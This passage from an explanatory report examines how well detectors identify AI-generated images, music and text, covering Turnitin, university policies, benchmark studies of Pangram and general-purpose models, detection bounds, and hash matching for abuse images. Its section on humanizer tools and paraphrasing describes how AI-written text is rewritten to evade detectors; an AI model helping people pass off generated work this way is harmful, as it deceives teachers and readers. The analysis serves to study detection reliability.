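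An operator could reduce PE-SMP's false flags by raising its threshold, though it would then miss more fakes. Its ranking is good enough that raising the threshold might work well. But the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 28 to about one in a million before flags became reliable at the lowest base rate in the example, and benchmarks are usually too small to confirm a rate that low. If a detector flagged none of 638 genuine photographs, that would rule out only rates above about one in 200. To establish a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test about three million genuine photographs and get no false flags. The largest external benchmark that Yu and colleagues used has 105,500 real images.

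Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could test PhotoDNA on nearly 20 billion pairs because 200,000 photographs form that many pairs. A classifier produces only one score per photograph, so a test of the same size would need nearly 20 billion photographs. Until somebody runs such a test, it remains possible that a good classifier could achieve false-positive rates as low as matching does, but none of the published work cited here comes close to demonstrating it.

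### Generated music on Deezer

Deezer estimates that about half of the uploads to its streaming service are now AI-generated, so even with a false-positive rate like PE-SMP's, nearly all of its detector's flags would be correct.

A few services, such as Suno and Udio, produce much of the generated music. Deezer can generate songs with them to use as training examples, and can do so again whenever one of them releases a new version. Distribution shift still occurs, but it is much easier to follow than on a social network, where a picture may come from any of hundreds of generators. A streaming service also usually receives a complete, good-quality recording, while a picture on a social network may be a screenshot of a screenshot.

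Music detectors can still fail for the same reasons as image detectors. Compression, a change of speed or re-recording through a loudspeaker could weaken the traces that a music-generation service leaves, and a new service could leave different ones. As with edited photographs, it is also unclear what a detector should flag in a song that combines a human singer with a generated accompaniment.

The high share of generated songs among Deezer's uploads makes its flags more likely to be right, but it doesn't make a musician's own song less likely to be wrongly flagged. When 75,000 generated songs made up 44% of daily uploads, about 95,000 other songs arrived each day. If a detector had caught nearly all the generated songs with a false-positive rate of 1%, almost 99% of its flags would have been right, but it would still have wrongly flagged about 950 songs a day. The musicians who made those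 songs would have no matching original to point to, and would need other evidence, such as studio recordings or drafts, to show that they had made the music themselves.

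## Turnitin: text matching and AI-writing detection in one product

A student wrongly accused of using AI has the same difficulty as a musician whose own song is flagged as AI-generated, because neither has an original to point to. Many universities check essays with Turnitin, which looks for both copied text and AI-generated text in each submission. It serves more than 71 million students, according to *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026). Teachers can get both results for the same essay, which allows an unusually direct comparison of matching and detection.

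### Looking up phrases

Turnitin launched its text matching in 2000 to catch essays that students shared with each other. Young explains how it works in *The new Turnitin Similarity Report*. The software ignores common words such as "and" and "the", breaks the rest of the essay into phrases, and gives each phrase an identifier. It looks up the identifiers in a database of about 1.8 billion student papers, more than 99 billion web pages and about 89 million articles from subscription publications, then compares possible matches more strictly to remove false ones. The teacher receives a similarity report that highlights the matching passages and identifies their sources. The similarity score is the percentage of the essay that matches something in the database.

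This kind of matching can tolerate some editing. In a simplified version where the phrases are overlapping runs of five words, a 20-word sentence contains 16 phrases. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves 11 intact, so the sentence still matches. A student would have to change at least four well-spaced words to alter all 16.

Turnitin tells users that its software does not check for plagiarism and that no similarity score is "acceptable" or "perfect", because correctly cited quotations, bibliographies and stock phrases also match. As with a film clip on YouTube, a match can be correct even when the copying is allowed. To help teachers judge, Turnitin's report sorts matches by whether the student used quotation marks and cited the source. A passage with a citation but no quotation marks may only need a correction.

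Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026) reports that 6.16% of submissions since April 2023 had a similarity score above 80%. Of these, 91% mainly matched other student papers and only about 1% mainly matched publications. Turnitin calls this "traditional" plagiarism, but some of it may be innocent because, as Young notes, technical problems can make a student's own drafts match one another.

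### What text matching misses

Suppose a journal article contains the sentence "The enclosure of common land drove many rural families into the towns." A student rewrites it as "Country households moved to cities once landowners had fenced off shared fields." The two sentences express the same idea but share no phrase, so a phrase lookup finds nothing. Translating an article from another language has the same effect. Students can also try to hide copied text by replacing letters with similar-looking characters, and since 2020 Turnitin has flagged such replacements separately.

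An essay bought from a ghostwriter is harder to catch with text matching, because it may be entirely new. Young acknowledges that a low similarity score can't rule out commissioned or AI-generated work. Turnitin reports that 6.86% of submissions had a similarity score above 80% in the three years before ChatGPT's release, and that the share has been slightly lower since. Meanwhile, the share that its AI detector scored at 80% or more rose from 3.3% in mid-2023 to 14.8% between October 2025 and February 2026 (Turnitin, 2026), though some of that rise may come from improvements to the detector.

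### The AI-writing score

Turnitin (2024) describes how an earlier version of the detector worked. A neural network scores a window of a few hundred words from 0 to 1 for how likely AI is to have written it. The window then moves forward by one sentence, and the network scores it again. Each sentence gets a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain it, and counts as AI-generated if this average exceeds a threshold. The detector labels the whole essay AI-generated if it counts more than 20% of the sentences as AI-generated.

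The percentage a teacher sees is the share of the essay's prose that the detector classifies as AI-written, not the probability that the student used AI.

Turnitin tested that version on several collections of documents:

| Documents | Number | Share labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Student papers from before 2019 | 719,877 | 0.51% |
| Human writing, English as a first language | about 9,000, together with the next row | 0.87% |
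| Human writing, English as a second language | | 0.86% |
| Fully or partly AI-generated documents | 2,970 | 91.2% |
| AI-generated documents reworded by AI | 1,768 | 78.3% |

The second-language result matters because critics often cite a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven. But Turnitin itself ran the tests in the table, and they show some distribution shift. The detector was trained mostly on GPT-3.5's writing and caught only 76.8% of documents from GPT-4. The best text detectors are now very accurate on unedited English prose, so the 2024 detection rates are probably out of date.

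Turnitin has long said that its false-positive rate is below 1% for documents that score above 20%. It replaces scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false positives are more common in that range. In August 2026 it stopped using a separate colour for text that a student had apparently reworded with AI, partly because the colour could make readers more certain about which tools the student had used than the evidence justified.

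Chechitelli wrote for Turnitin in 2023, in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". The company's *Using the AI Writing Report* more cautiously warns that the score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". The statements are compatible because strong evidence can still be too weak to justify a punishment by itself.

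### How a student can answer

If the similarity report matches a paragraph to a journal article, the teacher can read the two side by side. The student can point to the quotation marks, or show that both texts quote the same older source. An appeal panel can repeat the comparison. Judging a match is harder when the source is another student's essay, because somebody has to work out who copied from whom, but there is still a document to examine.

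Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that teachers at the Canadian university avoid AI detectors, notes that "an AI score points to nothing checkable". The AI report highlights suspicious sentences, and instructors can now let students see it, but the highlighting only shows where the detector found a pattern. If a student claims to have written a highlighted sentence, the teacher has nothing to compare it with.

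Teachers therefore look for other evidence, but *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of it is poor. A second detector may share the first one's flaws. Supposed signs of AI, such as formulaic prose or the word "delve", are common in AI writing because they occur in the human writing that models learned from. A change from a student's earlier style may only mean that the student has improved. These are good reasons for caution, but the evidence still has some value. A second detector, for example, adds information if its mistakes only partly overlap with the first one's.

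Invented references are an exception because anybody can check whether a cited article exists. Submitting them is misconduct whether a chatbot or the student made them up, so the university doesn't need to prove that the student used AI.

An innocent student's best defence is usually a set of drafts or a document's revision history. Bassett and colleagues point out that AI agents can now write and revise a document in stages, leaving a similar history, so drafts are weaker evidence than they used to be. A lack of drafts also proves little, particularly if nobody told the student to keep them. Turnitin sells a writing tool called Clarity that records how an essay develops, and in August 2026 it added the time of each writing session. Honest students can use this record to support their case, although a student could still cheat by retyping a chatbot's answer. Bassett and colleagues also worry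 that such surveillance will make students write more cautiously.

Disputes that reached the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales show how badly this can go. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, describes three cases from summaries that the ombudsman published in July 2025:

- A student whose first language was not English told a hearing that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel took this to mean that they had admitted paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint.
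- A university did not show an international student the evidence before the hearing, and dismissed their use of the writing tool Grammarly without explanation. The ombudsman upheld the complaint in full.
- A university penalised an autistic student and then cleared them on reconsideration. The same software had flagged the student's earlier work, which the university had also found to be entirely human-written.

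Complaints to an ombudsman are not a representative sample, so these cases don't show how often universities make such mistakes. In the first case, though, the detector's flag seems to have led the panel to treat an innocent explanation as a confession. A panel examining a matched passage could also misjudge the student's intentions, but it would know that the words appeared in both texts.

### An unknown base rate

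A teacher who accepts Turnitin's error rates still can't work out from them alone how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written. Bassett and colleagues consider a hypothetical detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. They calculate its precision on 1,000 papers when 10, 100 or 300 of them are AI-generated. The table adds the case of 200.

| AI-generated papers in 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
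|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 180 | 8 | 95.7% |
| 300 | 270 | 7 | 97.5% |

The same flag is right slightly less than half the time if one paper in a hundred is AI-generated, and about 96% of the time if one in five is. The university doesn't know what share of its papers are AI-generated. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which requires misconduct to be more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues conclude that a detector score can't meet this standard, even combined with the other indirect evidence they criticise.

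Their own numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. With these error rates, a flagged paper is more likely than not to be AI-generated if more than about 1.1% of all papers are, and the real share is almost certainly higher. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they put AI-generated text directly into their submissions. The survey counted students rather than papers, and some students may have underreported their use, but a share of papers below 1.1% would be surprising.

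A university can also learn something from how many papers its detector flags. If the false-positive rate is *f*, false flags can't make up more than a share *f* of all papers on average. If the detector flags a share *q* of all papers, then

$$\text{precision} \ge 1-\frac{f}{q}$$

Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 9.8% of submissions from British universities scored above 80%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, at least 90% of those flags would be correct. In the United States, where the share was 19.4%, at least 95% would be correct. In a course where the detector flags only 1.5% of papers, the flags would be much less reliable, because two thirds of them could be false.

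This calculation makes the unknown base rate a smaller problem, but it depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 5% for today's students, the guarantee for British universities would fall from 90% to 49%. Bassett and colleagues reasonably argue that Turnitin measured its false positives on essays from before 2019, and that students who now read a lot of AI-generated text may have begun to write more like it. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Universities could investigate by running the detector on essays that students had typed under supervision, although timed essays may differ from coursework.

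Better estimates also wouldn't settle whether it is fair to punish students because of a flag. If a university punished everyone whose paper was flagged in the 100-paper case, nine of the 99 students would be innocent. On average, the flags might meet a "more likely than not" standard, but those nine students would have no source to examine and perhaps no way to distinguish themselves from the other 90.

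### What universities have chosen

Curtin University in Western Australia disabled Turnitin's AI detection on 1 January 2026 but kept its text matching. The university's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) presents the change as a way of "fostering trust and clarity". *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* says teachers can ban AI in supervised assessments, such as exams and oral examinations, but that banning it in unsupervised work is "inadvisable" because they can't reliably detect its use. Teachers also may not use other companies' detectors. Curtin has therefore changed its assessments so that fewer decisions depend on knowing whether AI wrote an essay.

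Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026 but kept its text matching. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) gives three reasons for the decision.

The first is the number of false positives. The university ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024, and Davis calculates that a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. This is slightly too high because it assumes that students wrote every paper themselves. Davis also gives Turnitin's claimed rate as 1–2%, while the company says it is below 1%. The 0.51% rate from Turnitin's 2024 test would still mean about 760 wrong flags. Davis doesn't say how many flags were correct, so readers can't work out from the memo what share were wrong.

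The second reason is the distress that false accusations cause. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing board's cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser submitted only a detector result as evidence. Many instructors were therefore relying on the score alone, which Turnitin warns against, though the students in these cases were not necessarily innocent.

The third objection is that students could not see the AI report before their instructor did, so they could not raise problems early. According to Turnitin's current guide, instructors can share the report, which weakens this objection, but seeing a score doesn't give a student a way to disprove it.

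Other universities have kept the detector. University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* argues that the debate has often been about poor-quality free online detectors, and that critics wrongly assume a high score automatically leads to an allegation. This is a reasonable defence if teachers treat the score only as a reason to look more closely. But Washington State also had a rule against relying on a detector alone, and instructors still brought cases with no other evidence.

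Text matching has been less controversial, but some universities now object to how Turnitin might use the essays it collects. In July 2026 the company announced changes to its user agreement that could have let it develop AI tools with student submissions. After protests it postponed them until at least September 2027, according to Carrillo. The University of Southampton had already declined to renew its contract, Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reported in August, although Turnitin denied the accusations. By November, University College London was reviewing its use of Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). If many universities stopped contributing essays to the database, text matching would become less useful, because student papers account for most of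 the heaviest matches.

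## Detectors of AI-written text in 2026: a classifier that often works

Much of the distrust of AI-text detectors dates from 2023. OpenAI released a free detector that January and withdrew it in July, citing its low accuracy. In a study published the same year, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. Schnell notes that 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%.

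Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each based on the words before it, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

If a language model assigns every word in a text a one-in-ten chance, the text has a perplexity of 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing scores low. Writing by people who know fewer English words and stick to familiar constructions also scores low, which largely explains why detectors flagged so many of the TOEFL essays as AI-written.

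The best detectors of 2026 make far fewer such mistakes. They are the strongest evidence that detection need not struggle when there is no original to compare a file with.

### Almost no false flags

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. AI had written 16,149 of them entirely. One detector was Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others were general-purpose models working from a prompt alone, which told them to quote evidence and estimate what share of the prose AI had written. An estimate of at least half counted as flagging the document as AI-written.

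| Detector | Fully AI-written texts detected | False flags among 9,687 human texts in English |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | about 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | about 210 |

One of the study's authors works for Pangram Labs and another for Google DeepMind, the companies that made the two detectors with the fewest false positives. That calls for some caution, but the datasets are public and rival companies' models did nearly as well.

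The researchers also left 2,002 human-labelled texts out of the false-positive count, including all those not in English, because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. Leaving these texts out makes the detectors look slightly better. Even if people wrote all 11,689 human-labelled texts, Pangram wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of them and Gemini about 0.3%.

These figures also remove much of the concern that detectors wrongly flag non-native writers. The human texts include 657 essays by people learning English. Pangram's accuracy of 99.9% means it made at most 17 errors on human texts, so it flagged at most about 3% of those essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports a similar result for GPTZero, another commercial detector, which flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. The researchers found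 no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* separately tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 ordinary web pages, drawn at random from before 2022, when AI-written text was very rare online. Given up to 750 words of each page, Pangram 4 flagged two pages as AI-written, while a smaller Pangram model that anyone can download flagged 1,593 of the same pages. One detector's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company.

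Old web pages may make the test too easy, because Pangram may have trained on some of them. Most detectors learn human writing from text published before 2022, since later text may be AI-written, as Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra point out in *SnapJudge* (2026). Newer writing is harder to use as a test. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and nobody knows which was right.

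### What a flag is worth

Pangram raised no false flags on 9,687 texts, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate above about one in 3,200. On texts like these, a flag from Pangram multiplies the odds that AI wrote the text by at least 3,000, compared with 27 for the image detector PE-SMP. If AI wrote 1% of the texts that a service receives, at least 97% of the flags will be correct. If AI wrote only 100 in a million, that minimum falls to about 24%, because a million texts could produce about 300 false flags and only 97 true ones.

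A classifier can evidently have a very low false-positive rate without an original to compare against. Pangram 4 flagged about one old web page in 10,000, while PhotoDNA's false-match rate on celebrity portraits, with a list of five million entries, would be about one in 3,900 even at the stricter threshold. Matching still looks far better on real traffic, where the rough estimate for Microsoft was one wrong flag in 70 million files.

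As at universities, a flag still leaves people with little to check. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The author denies using AI. Verdicts from general-purpose models can at least include reasons, such as hedged assertions and morals stated outright, but people write that way too.

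### Other languages and mathematical proofs

Pangram does worse on material unlike ordinary English prose. In a test by the same researchers who tried it on web pages, it caught only 71% of a collection of AI-written texts in other languages, including Chinese, German and Russian.

Huang and colleagues found a larger drop in mathematics. They removed proofs from papers written before 2022 and asked language models to write replacements using the rest of each paper. Pangram 4 detected 32% of the proofs by the five most advanced models when given text extracted from a PDF, a process that garbles many formulas.

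Much of the problem was Pangram's threshold and training. When the researchers lowered the threshold until Pangram flagged 0.1% of human passages, its detection rate doubled to 66%. Their own detector, SnapJudge, which was trained on similar passages and examines an image of the page instead of extracted text, caught 92% at the same false-positive rate. As with the video detector GenD-PE, the material contained good evidence of its origin that Pangram had not learned to use.

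### Who wrote a refined abstract?

People often write a text themselves and then ask AI to improve it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tests how two commercial detectors treat such texts. The researchers collected 642 abstracts of academic papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash refine each abstract and write a new one from the article alone, then ran every version through both detectors.

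| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts, refined by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Originals from 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The same abstracts, refined by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts by AI, both periods | about 97% | about 85% |

Pangram flagged 64.4% of the refined abstracts in the older group. That figure is a detection rate if a refined abstract counts as AI-written, and a false-positive rate if it counts as the author's own work. A better classifier could not settle which description is right, because the answer depends only on how "AI-written" is defined.

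Karr and colleagues treat the refined abstracts as a stand-in for light editing that guidelines would permit. But their prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the prose, improve it and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. So the test doesn't show how often the detectors would flag abstracts in which AI had only fixed mistakes.

The flags on recent originals could be errors, or the writers could have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry ones. If theologians' writing style caused false flags, Pangram should also have flagged some of their older abstracts, but it flagged none of 74. So AI use is the more likely explanation for most of the recent flags, unless theological prose has changed a great deal in ten years.

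Researchers and companies draw the boundary in different places:

| Source of the definition | What counts as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Datasets used by Desai and colleagues | Prose that has passed through a language model, however light the edit |
| Pangram 4.1 | Fully AI-written text, with a separate "AI-assisted" label for text that AI has edited beyond a set amount |
| GPTZero | Text that AI mainly produced, including human text that it rewrote |
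| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Text that a language model generated or revised |

In the lightest edits that Desai and colleagues included, AI changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's definition would leave many such texts unflagged, so the researchers did not score it on the 8,539 documents in which AI had written or edited prose based on a person's ideas. Its 97% figure covers only fully AI-written text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope, so the detector cannot reliably classify an essay that a student wrote in Spanish and had a chatbot translate.

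A student can also take every idea from a chatbot and write it up in their own words. Desai and colleagues studied 50 stories that people wrote this way. Pangram labelled 48 of them human, which is correct about who chose the words but doesn't help a teacher who wanted the student to do the thinking. When the researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon about the ideas instead, the models attributed them to AI in 72% and 62% of the stories, respectively.

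### Rewriting tools

Companies sell programs, often called humanizers, that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Karr and colleagues ran their AI-generated abstracts through one called Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero then missed more than 96% of them.

Paraphrasing already helped AI-written text evade detectors in 2023. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a language model rephrase AI-written passages up to five times in succession. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate of a classifier OpenAI built for its earlier model GPT-2 fell from 100% to 60%.

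The tools vary widely. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined an October 2026 leaderboard that ran 33 AI-written texts through 11 commercial tools and scored the results with seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 across the tools, and was at least 0.60 for nine of them. The worst performer was Undetectable AI, the same brand that had been so effective against Pangram and GPTZero. The two tests used different texts and possibly different settings, and the detectors may also have become better at recognizing its output. A tool that worked last term may therefore not work now, but most of the current ones seem to work fairly well.

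Rewriting can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found 20 texts, out of 33, that contained a number, a name or a quoted phrase they could check. Depending on the tool, rewriting changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those texts. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample wordings rather than real quotations. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Someone publishing a news article would have to check the rewritten version carefully, while a student might not notice or care about the changes.

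Detectors can still catch some AI text after it has been rewritten. Wang and colleagues ran AI versions of texts from US government agencies through an open rewriting model, then asked Jev, a general-purpose model, whether a person or an AI had written each text, including the human originals. Jev's AUC was 0.86, while four established detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.69. However, at a threshold of 0.5, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written, so it would need a much stricter threshold for its flags to be reliable.

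Unlike evading PhotoDNA, using these tools takes no technical skill, since a student can paste an essay into a website. The very high detection rates for AI text therefore apply only to people who don't try to hide it.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that machine text would become harder for any detector to identify as language models learned to write more like people. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is one minus the overlap in Schnell's formula. TV is also the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. If 60% of machine texts and 10% of human texts belong to some set, TV is at least 0.5.

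The texts that a detector flags form such a set. A machine produces one of them with probability *d*, the detection rate, and a person does so with probability *f*, the false-positive rate. The gap between the two can't exceed TV, so

$$d \le f + \mathrm{TV}$$

On a graph of *d* against *f*, the highest possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at *f* = 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV²)/2, and the area under the flat part is TV. Together they give the highest AUC that any detector could have:

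$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If TV is 0.1, the AUC limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, which is only slightly better than guessing. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 11% of machine texts. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875. An AUC above 0.9 requires a TV of more than about 0.55.

The bound is a theorem, so its practical effect depends on the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues offered some evidence, from simulated data and estimates on real text, that TV is smaller for more advanced models. They also warned that an adversary could train a model to imitate a particular group of people.

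### More text, more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but consider the conclusion too pessimistic, because TV depends on how much text the detector sees. Somebody investigating a suspicious social media account, for example, can examine hundreds of posts. For *n* independent samples, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}$$

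where *I*, the Chernoff information, is positive unless the two sources are identical, and *o*(*n*) is a correction that becomes negligible compared with *n*. However similar the sources are, the distance approaches 1 as the samples accumulate.

Suppose a certain kind of phrase appears in 55% of a machine's sentences and 45% of a person's, and their writing doesn't otherwise differ. A single sentence is almost no evidence of which one wrote it, but a detector can get stronger evidence by counting these phrases across a longer text.

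| Independent sentences | TV | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

The amount of text required grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance requires about four times as much text. Sentences in a real essay also depend on one another, so each adds less evidence than in this example. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, where detection requires more samples than it would if they were independent.

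The amount of text available from one source depends on the application, as Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*. A social network can wait for an account to post more, but a teacher with one 500-word essay can't make it longer, and the student's earlier essays don't show who wrote this one.

### How different human and machine text are

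The inequality behind the bound also means that if a detector works well, the two sources must be far apart, because TV is at least *d* − *f*. Pangram's detection rate of 96.7% with no false flags implies a TV of about 0.97 for the texts that Desai and colleagues used, which averaged 751 words. At that distance the limit on AUC is above 0.999, so the theorem hardly restricts detection of unedited English prose.

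Some of the distance may come from how researchers assembled the datasets. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which line breaks alone distinguished human from machine text in several scientific collections. Desai and colleagues tested for one such shortcut by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. Three leading models changed at most four of their verdicts on the prose, no more than when they were rerun on the same text.

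Language models have improved greatly since 2023, yet their unedited prose is still easy to tell from a person's. One likely reason is that companies train them to give helpful answers rather than to write like ordinary people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial detectors mistook text from base models for human writing. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet had this further training. The finished models also have styles recognisable enough that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer who tried could probably make a model's prose considerably harder to tell from a person's.

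But a detector's failure doesn't show that human and machine text are close. On mathematical proofs, Pangram's results implied only that TV was at least about 0.3, while SnapJudge's showed that it was at least 0.9. Rewritten text may also be further from human text than detectors' failures suggest. In the test on government documents, Jev caught 57% of the rewritten versions at a false-positive rate of 5%, which implies a TV of at least about 0.5 between those versions and the human originals. The distance for text from the commercial rewriting tools is unknown, so their success at evading detection may be due more to weaknesses in current detectors than to any fundamental limit.

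## AI-generated abuse images: content that is on no list

Researchers can test text detectors on tens of thousands of essays and news articles, which anyone may collect. A detector for new images of child sexual abuse is much harder to build and check because very few people may lawfully hold such images. PhotoDNA and similar matchers avoid this difficulty by looking only for listed images, so they miss every image the first time it appears, whether it is a new photograph or AI-generated.

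### How much a list can catch

Suppose people upload each distinct image *k* times, and a hotline lists it immediately after the first upload. Matching misses that first upload but can catch the rest, so the largest share of uploads it can catch is

$$\frac{k-1}{k}=1-\frac{1}{k}$$

If some images circulate more than others, the formula still holds with *k* as the average, but the average doesn't show how unevenly the matches are spread across images. If one image has 1,000 uploads and 99 others have one each, matching can catch 91% of all uploads, but all the uploads it catches are copies of that one image.

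Generative AI lowers *k* because a new image takes almost no effort to make. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* mentions creators who generate large sets of images of the same child. Each distinct image in a set generally needs its own entry on the list.

The formula is also too optimistic, because many first uploads go unreported and listing takes time. Suppose instead that each upload of an unlisted image has a chance *r* of getting it listed. The expected share that matching catches is then

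$$1-\frac{1-(1-r)^k}{rk}$$

which is the same as the first formula when *r* is 1.

| Uploads per image (*k*) | Listed after the first upload | Each upload has a 10% chance of leading to a listing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 1.25 (a quarter of images uploaded twice, the rest once) | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A delay in listing an image does little harm if the image circulates for years, and Sexton says some known material has circulated for decades. The delay matters far more for images that are uploaded only a few times.

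A matcher can catch copies of a generated image once that image is listed, as with any other image. Some generated images become popular and recirculate.

### What the counts measure

The published figures do not show *k*, because they measure how much AI-generated material analysts and companies have found, not how often each image circulates. The IWF's analysts review each item and count those that meet the British legal definition of abuse material. NCMEC, the American clearing house, mostly counts reports, which may concern anything from a finished image to a failed attempt to make one.

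| Organisation and period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IWF, 2025 | 4,586 | Realistic AI-generated images that analysts judged illegal |
| IWF, 2025 | 3,443 | AI-generated videos that analysts judged illegal |
| IWF, January to June 2026 | 6,310 | AI-generated images that analysts judged illegal |
| NCMEC, 2025 | more than 1.5 million | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| NCMEC, 2025 | more than 7,000 | Reports of users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material |
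| NCMEC, 2023 to 2025 | more than 158,000 | Files that NCMEC's staff labelled as AI-generated |

*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a half-year figure about 40% higher than the total for all of 2025. Videos rose even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Yet AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. That year it added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list, according to IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. Even if all 8,029 AI-generated items were among them, they would be less than 3% of the new entries. So most of the material that had been missing from the list was not AI-generated, as far as the analysts could tell.

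IWF analysts can't always tell whether an image is synthetic. The IWF says they often recognise one only because they know the victim it depicts. They are in effect comparing the picture with known originals, which fails when the child is unknown or doesn't exist, so the IWF's count of generated images probably misses some. The count also depends on how many images the analysts have time to assess, so some of its growth could come from the IWF assessing more images.

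NCMEC's headline figure of 1.5 million reports is much less informative than it looks. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of them, and none of those contained actionable information. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the remaining 400,000 or so. About half lack information on how the user or company used AI. Of the rest, roughly 80% concern abuse files that companies found in AI training data or that users put into AI tools. Many of these files could already be on a list, so matching may be useful for checking what goes into an AI system even where it can't recognise what comes out.

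The two organisations also receive reports about fakes of real children. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports to Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, included sexual images that the child believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The counts are based on what the children believed, and not every image met the legal definition of abuse material.

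### Classifiers for unseen images

Companies use classifiers to find unlisted images. An organisation that may lawfully hold the material trains them on confirmed abuse images and on innocent pictures. The innocent pictures that are hardest to classify are probably those that resemble abuse images in some way, such as a family photograph of a toddler in the bath or legal pornography with a young-looking adult.

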